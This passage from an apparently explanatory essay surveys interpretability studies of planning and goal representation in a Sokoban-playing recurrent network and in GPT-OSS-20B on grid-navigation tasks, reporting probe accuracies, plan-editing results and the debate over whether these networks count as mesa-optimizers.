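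In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside such a network. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that a layer held for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

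The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At every step they added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route. They also marked the first move of the long route until the agent made it. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same edit with random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same edit with random directions |
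|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits specified only the first move of the long route, and the network produced the rest, so it was not simply responding to the edited square. This also suggests that the parts of a plan depend on one another, as expected if the network works out a route to a destination. In other examples, the decoded plans adapted to extra boxes and to walls that appeared or disappeared during the level.

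Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a similar network on standard difficult levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe for box movements could predict at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps ahead. When they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. An agent with only a stored plan would have continued with the bad one. Something must therefore stay the same when the plan changes, though it could be as simple as a fixed way of turning each new view of the board into a plan.

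### Time to think

If the network works out its plan gradually, extra time should help. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the plans they decoded predicted its later actions more and more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time around when its plans could first be decoded.

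Taufeeque and colleagues found that letting the agent wait for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, while waiting for more than 16 gave slightly worse results. Waiting helped more on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

The agent also gains planning time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle early in a level without touching any boxes, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts circling, and they improve faster than usual while it circles. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its circles with waiting.

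These results are strong evidence of planning rather than reflex, but weaker evidence of a goal. A system could keep refining its routes from boxes to targets without a separate state representing that the boxes should be on the targets.

### Where the targets come in

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes to predict which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next, which are closer to goals than movements are. The table compares these probes with the ones for movement. The prediction score combines missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 100. The last column counts an edit as a success if any of the available alternatives worked.

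| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that worked, on average | In the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box leaves a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent leaves a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The information nearest to a goal is the hardest to read and has the least effect on behaviour. The weak result for targets doesn't prove that the network has no usable state for the next target, because editing along a probe's direction can work poorly, as in the taxi model. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, shows that it worked poorly here too. The study found that single channels stand for movements in particular directions. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement succeeded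 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for editing along the probe's direction.

Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry parts of the plan. Activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

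The plan is compositional in a fairly strong sense. A square and a direction combine to represent a push, and the same weights process that combination everywhere on the board. The network can also represent two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

The researchers also traced how the weights build a route. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target. Activity for "push right" starts at the box and spreads right one square at a time, while activity for the same push starts beside the target and spreads left, until the two meet. A wall produces negative activity, which travels back along the route and cancels it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both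 routes stayed active. In their earlier study, they had found no evidence of competing plans held at the same time, though they reported this with low confidence.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in the later study that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They argue that activity in the plan channels works like a learned estimate of how good each push is. Unlike the training reward, this estimate doesn't include the penalty for each step. The network normally chooses short routes only because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

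The evidence that the network compares routes and selects one is convincing. But the goal isn't a part in the way a push is. Eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, which is information about the board. The weights make the targets places to push boxes towards by starting routes there. Giving this agent a different goal, such as clearing boxes off targets, would apparently require changing those weights. Nothing in training favoured storing the goal in a replaceable form, because the goal never changed.

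### A language model on a grid

Language models often receive new goals in their prompts, so a replaceable representation of the goal would be more useful to them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model was given a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a marked square, one move at a time.

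Its behaviour passed some tests of combination. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or exchanging the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would compete with the task as the attraction to the corner did in the maze.

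They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A non-linear probe classified up to 76 percent of squares correctly, compared with 39 percent for a linear one on grids of the same size. Even on the largest grids, the non-linear probe placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average. After the model reasoned about its move, the map was harder to recover and the next move was easier to predict.

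The researchers used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its apparent beliefs. On average, 57.9 percent of its wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. An agent with a clear goal and a false belief should make mistakes of this kind, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong move would also be right on that map. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a slightly misplaced goal can easily make a wrong move look right. The true map also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded one did.

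Arghal and colleagues tried interchange interventions between grids that differed in the location of the goal or the agent, but these mostly failed. Changing a single layer at the positions where their probes had decoded the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Doing so at the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't isolate a record of the goal's location, let alone a state of wanting to get there.

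All these interventions change where things are. To look for the goal itself, researchers could keep the grid the same and change the instruction, so that the model has to reach the key in one run and the marked square in another. If copying a small part of the model's state between those runs redirected the model on grids of any layout, without changing its map, there would be good reason to call that part the goal.
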